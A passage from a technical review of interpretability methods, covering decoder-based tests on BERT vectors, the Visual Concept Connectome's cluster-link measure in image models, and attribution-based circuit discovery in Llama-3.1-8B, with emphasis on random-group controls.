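Even a very accurate prediction would not settle the causal question, because the decoder is a separate network and may compute layer 12's vectors differently from BERT's own layers. An interchange intervention could compare the two directly. A researcher would change one word's prototype in the decoder, replace that word's vector in BERT with one that has the new prototype, and check whether the decoder predicts the resulting change in layer 12.

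### Links between clusters in image models

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, measured how clusters in one layer of an image model affect clusters in a later one. For each class of object, they divided 50 images into regions according to the model's vectors at each layer. They ran each region through the model with the rest of the image set to zero, to remove the influence of the surroundings. They then used k-means to group the regions into 25 clusters per layer and dropped the smallest clusters.

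To measure the link from an earlier to a later cluster, they train a linear classifier to distinguish the earlier cluster's regions from random images. This gives a direction $v$ in the earlier layer that points towards the cluster. They then ask whether a small step along $v$ brings the later vector closer to the later centroid $q$. For a region $x$ from the later cluster,

$$S(x) = -\nabla \lVert f(x) - q \rVert \cdot v$$

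where $f$ is the computation between the two layers and the gradient is taken in the earlier one. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which $S(x)$ is positive. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying explanation requires it.) A strength of 0.5 is what chance would give. They repeat the measurement with 20 sets of random images and keep only links that differ significantly from 0.5.

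In VGG16, clusters of wheels and of asphalt were both linked to a later cluster of wheels on the road. Kowal and colleagues also used the links to study mistakes. When another network misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the regions showing the tricycle's folding hood matched rickshaw clusters from the second of four layers onwards, which may explain the error.

The clusters were checked by pushing the model's vectors away from a cluster's centroid, which reduced accuracy faster than pushing them in random directions. The links were checked against the score the model gave to the correct class, and clusters with stronger paths to the output had higher total scores. But each total adds up the scores of all regions in a cluster, which favors large clusters. The average score per region would have been a better measure.

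The method goes further than an overlap table because it runs through the model's own computation, but it differs from the tests above in three important ways. First, the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while replacing one word's vector with another is a large change. Second, the strength of a link ignores the size of the effect, so a cluster that moves every region slightly in the right direction gets a perfect score. Third, the method doesn't distinguish between a cluster that the layers compute and one that they pass on unchanged. In ResNet50 and the transformers in the study, a cluster that passes through the residual stream unchanged could have a strong link to its own copy. VGG16 has no residual stream, so its layers have to compute every later vector afresh.

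For words, running each region alone would mean feeding the model single words, which loses context, as already described. The statistical control is easier to adapt to words. A researcher could measure the links from random groups of tokens and keep a link between real clusters only if it is clearly stronger than those.

### Grouping examples by how the model processes them

The tests so far start with groups of similar vectors and check whether the model treats their members alike. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, instead start with the model's computation, grouping whole prompts by the parts of the model that contributed to the answer. Researchers call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. They consider a circuit faithful if the model behaves the same way with everything else disabled.

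Rai and colleagues first show that a faithful circuit may combine unrelated processes. They scored circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a disabled one. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on identifying which object is in a box. A single circuit derived from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, but these high scores did not show that it contained two mechanisms.

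To separate mechanisms, the method computes an attribution score for every connection in the model on each prompt. For each prompt, it marks the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution and compresses that set to 20 numbers. It then clusters the prompts with k-means, derives a circuit from each cluster, and tests the circuit on new prompts. The control derives circuits in the same way from random groups of prompts.

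When the data came from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, and its circuit worked well only on prompts from that task. The evidence is weaker within a single task. Among 136 pairs of task variants, Rai and colleagues found seven in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The circuits from the clusters showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven, while those from random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, the clusters did not consistently do better than random groups.

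The random control is the most useful part to copy. Without it, a reader might have taken the four clear divisions as strong support, even though random groups produced two. The swap and centroid tests should also put a random partition through the same steps as the real one, including any search for directions or choice of donors.

The grouping method could also be adapted to word vectors. For each token in a later cluster, a researcher could compute how much each earlier word, attention component and feed-forward layer contributed to its position near the centroid, and then cluster those contributions. Suppose half of a criticism cluster at layer 9 consists of words that were already critical at layer 8, and the other half consists of neutral words, such as "long", that became critical because of their neighbours. It would be true only of the first half that one cluster becomes the other.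 An average over the whole cluster would hide this difference, as the scores of the mixed circuit did, so researchers should report all three tests separately for each group.
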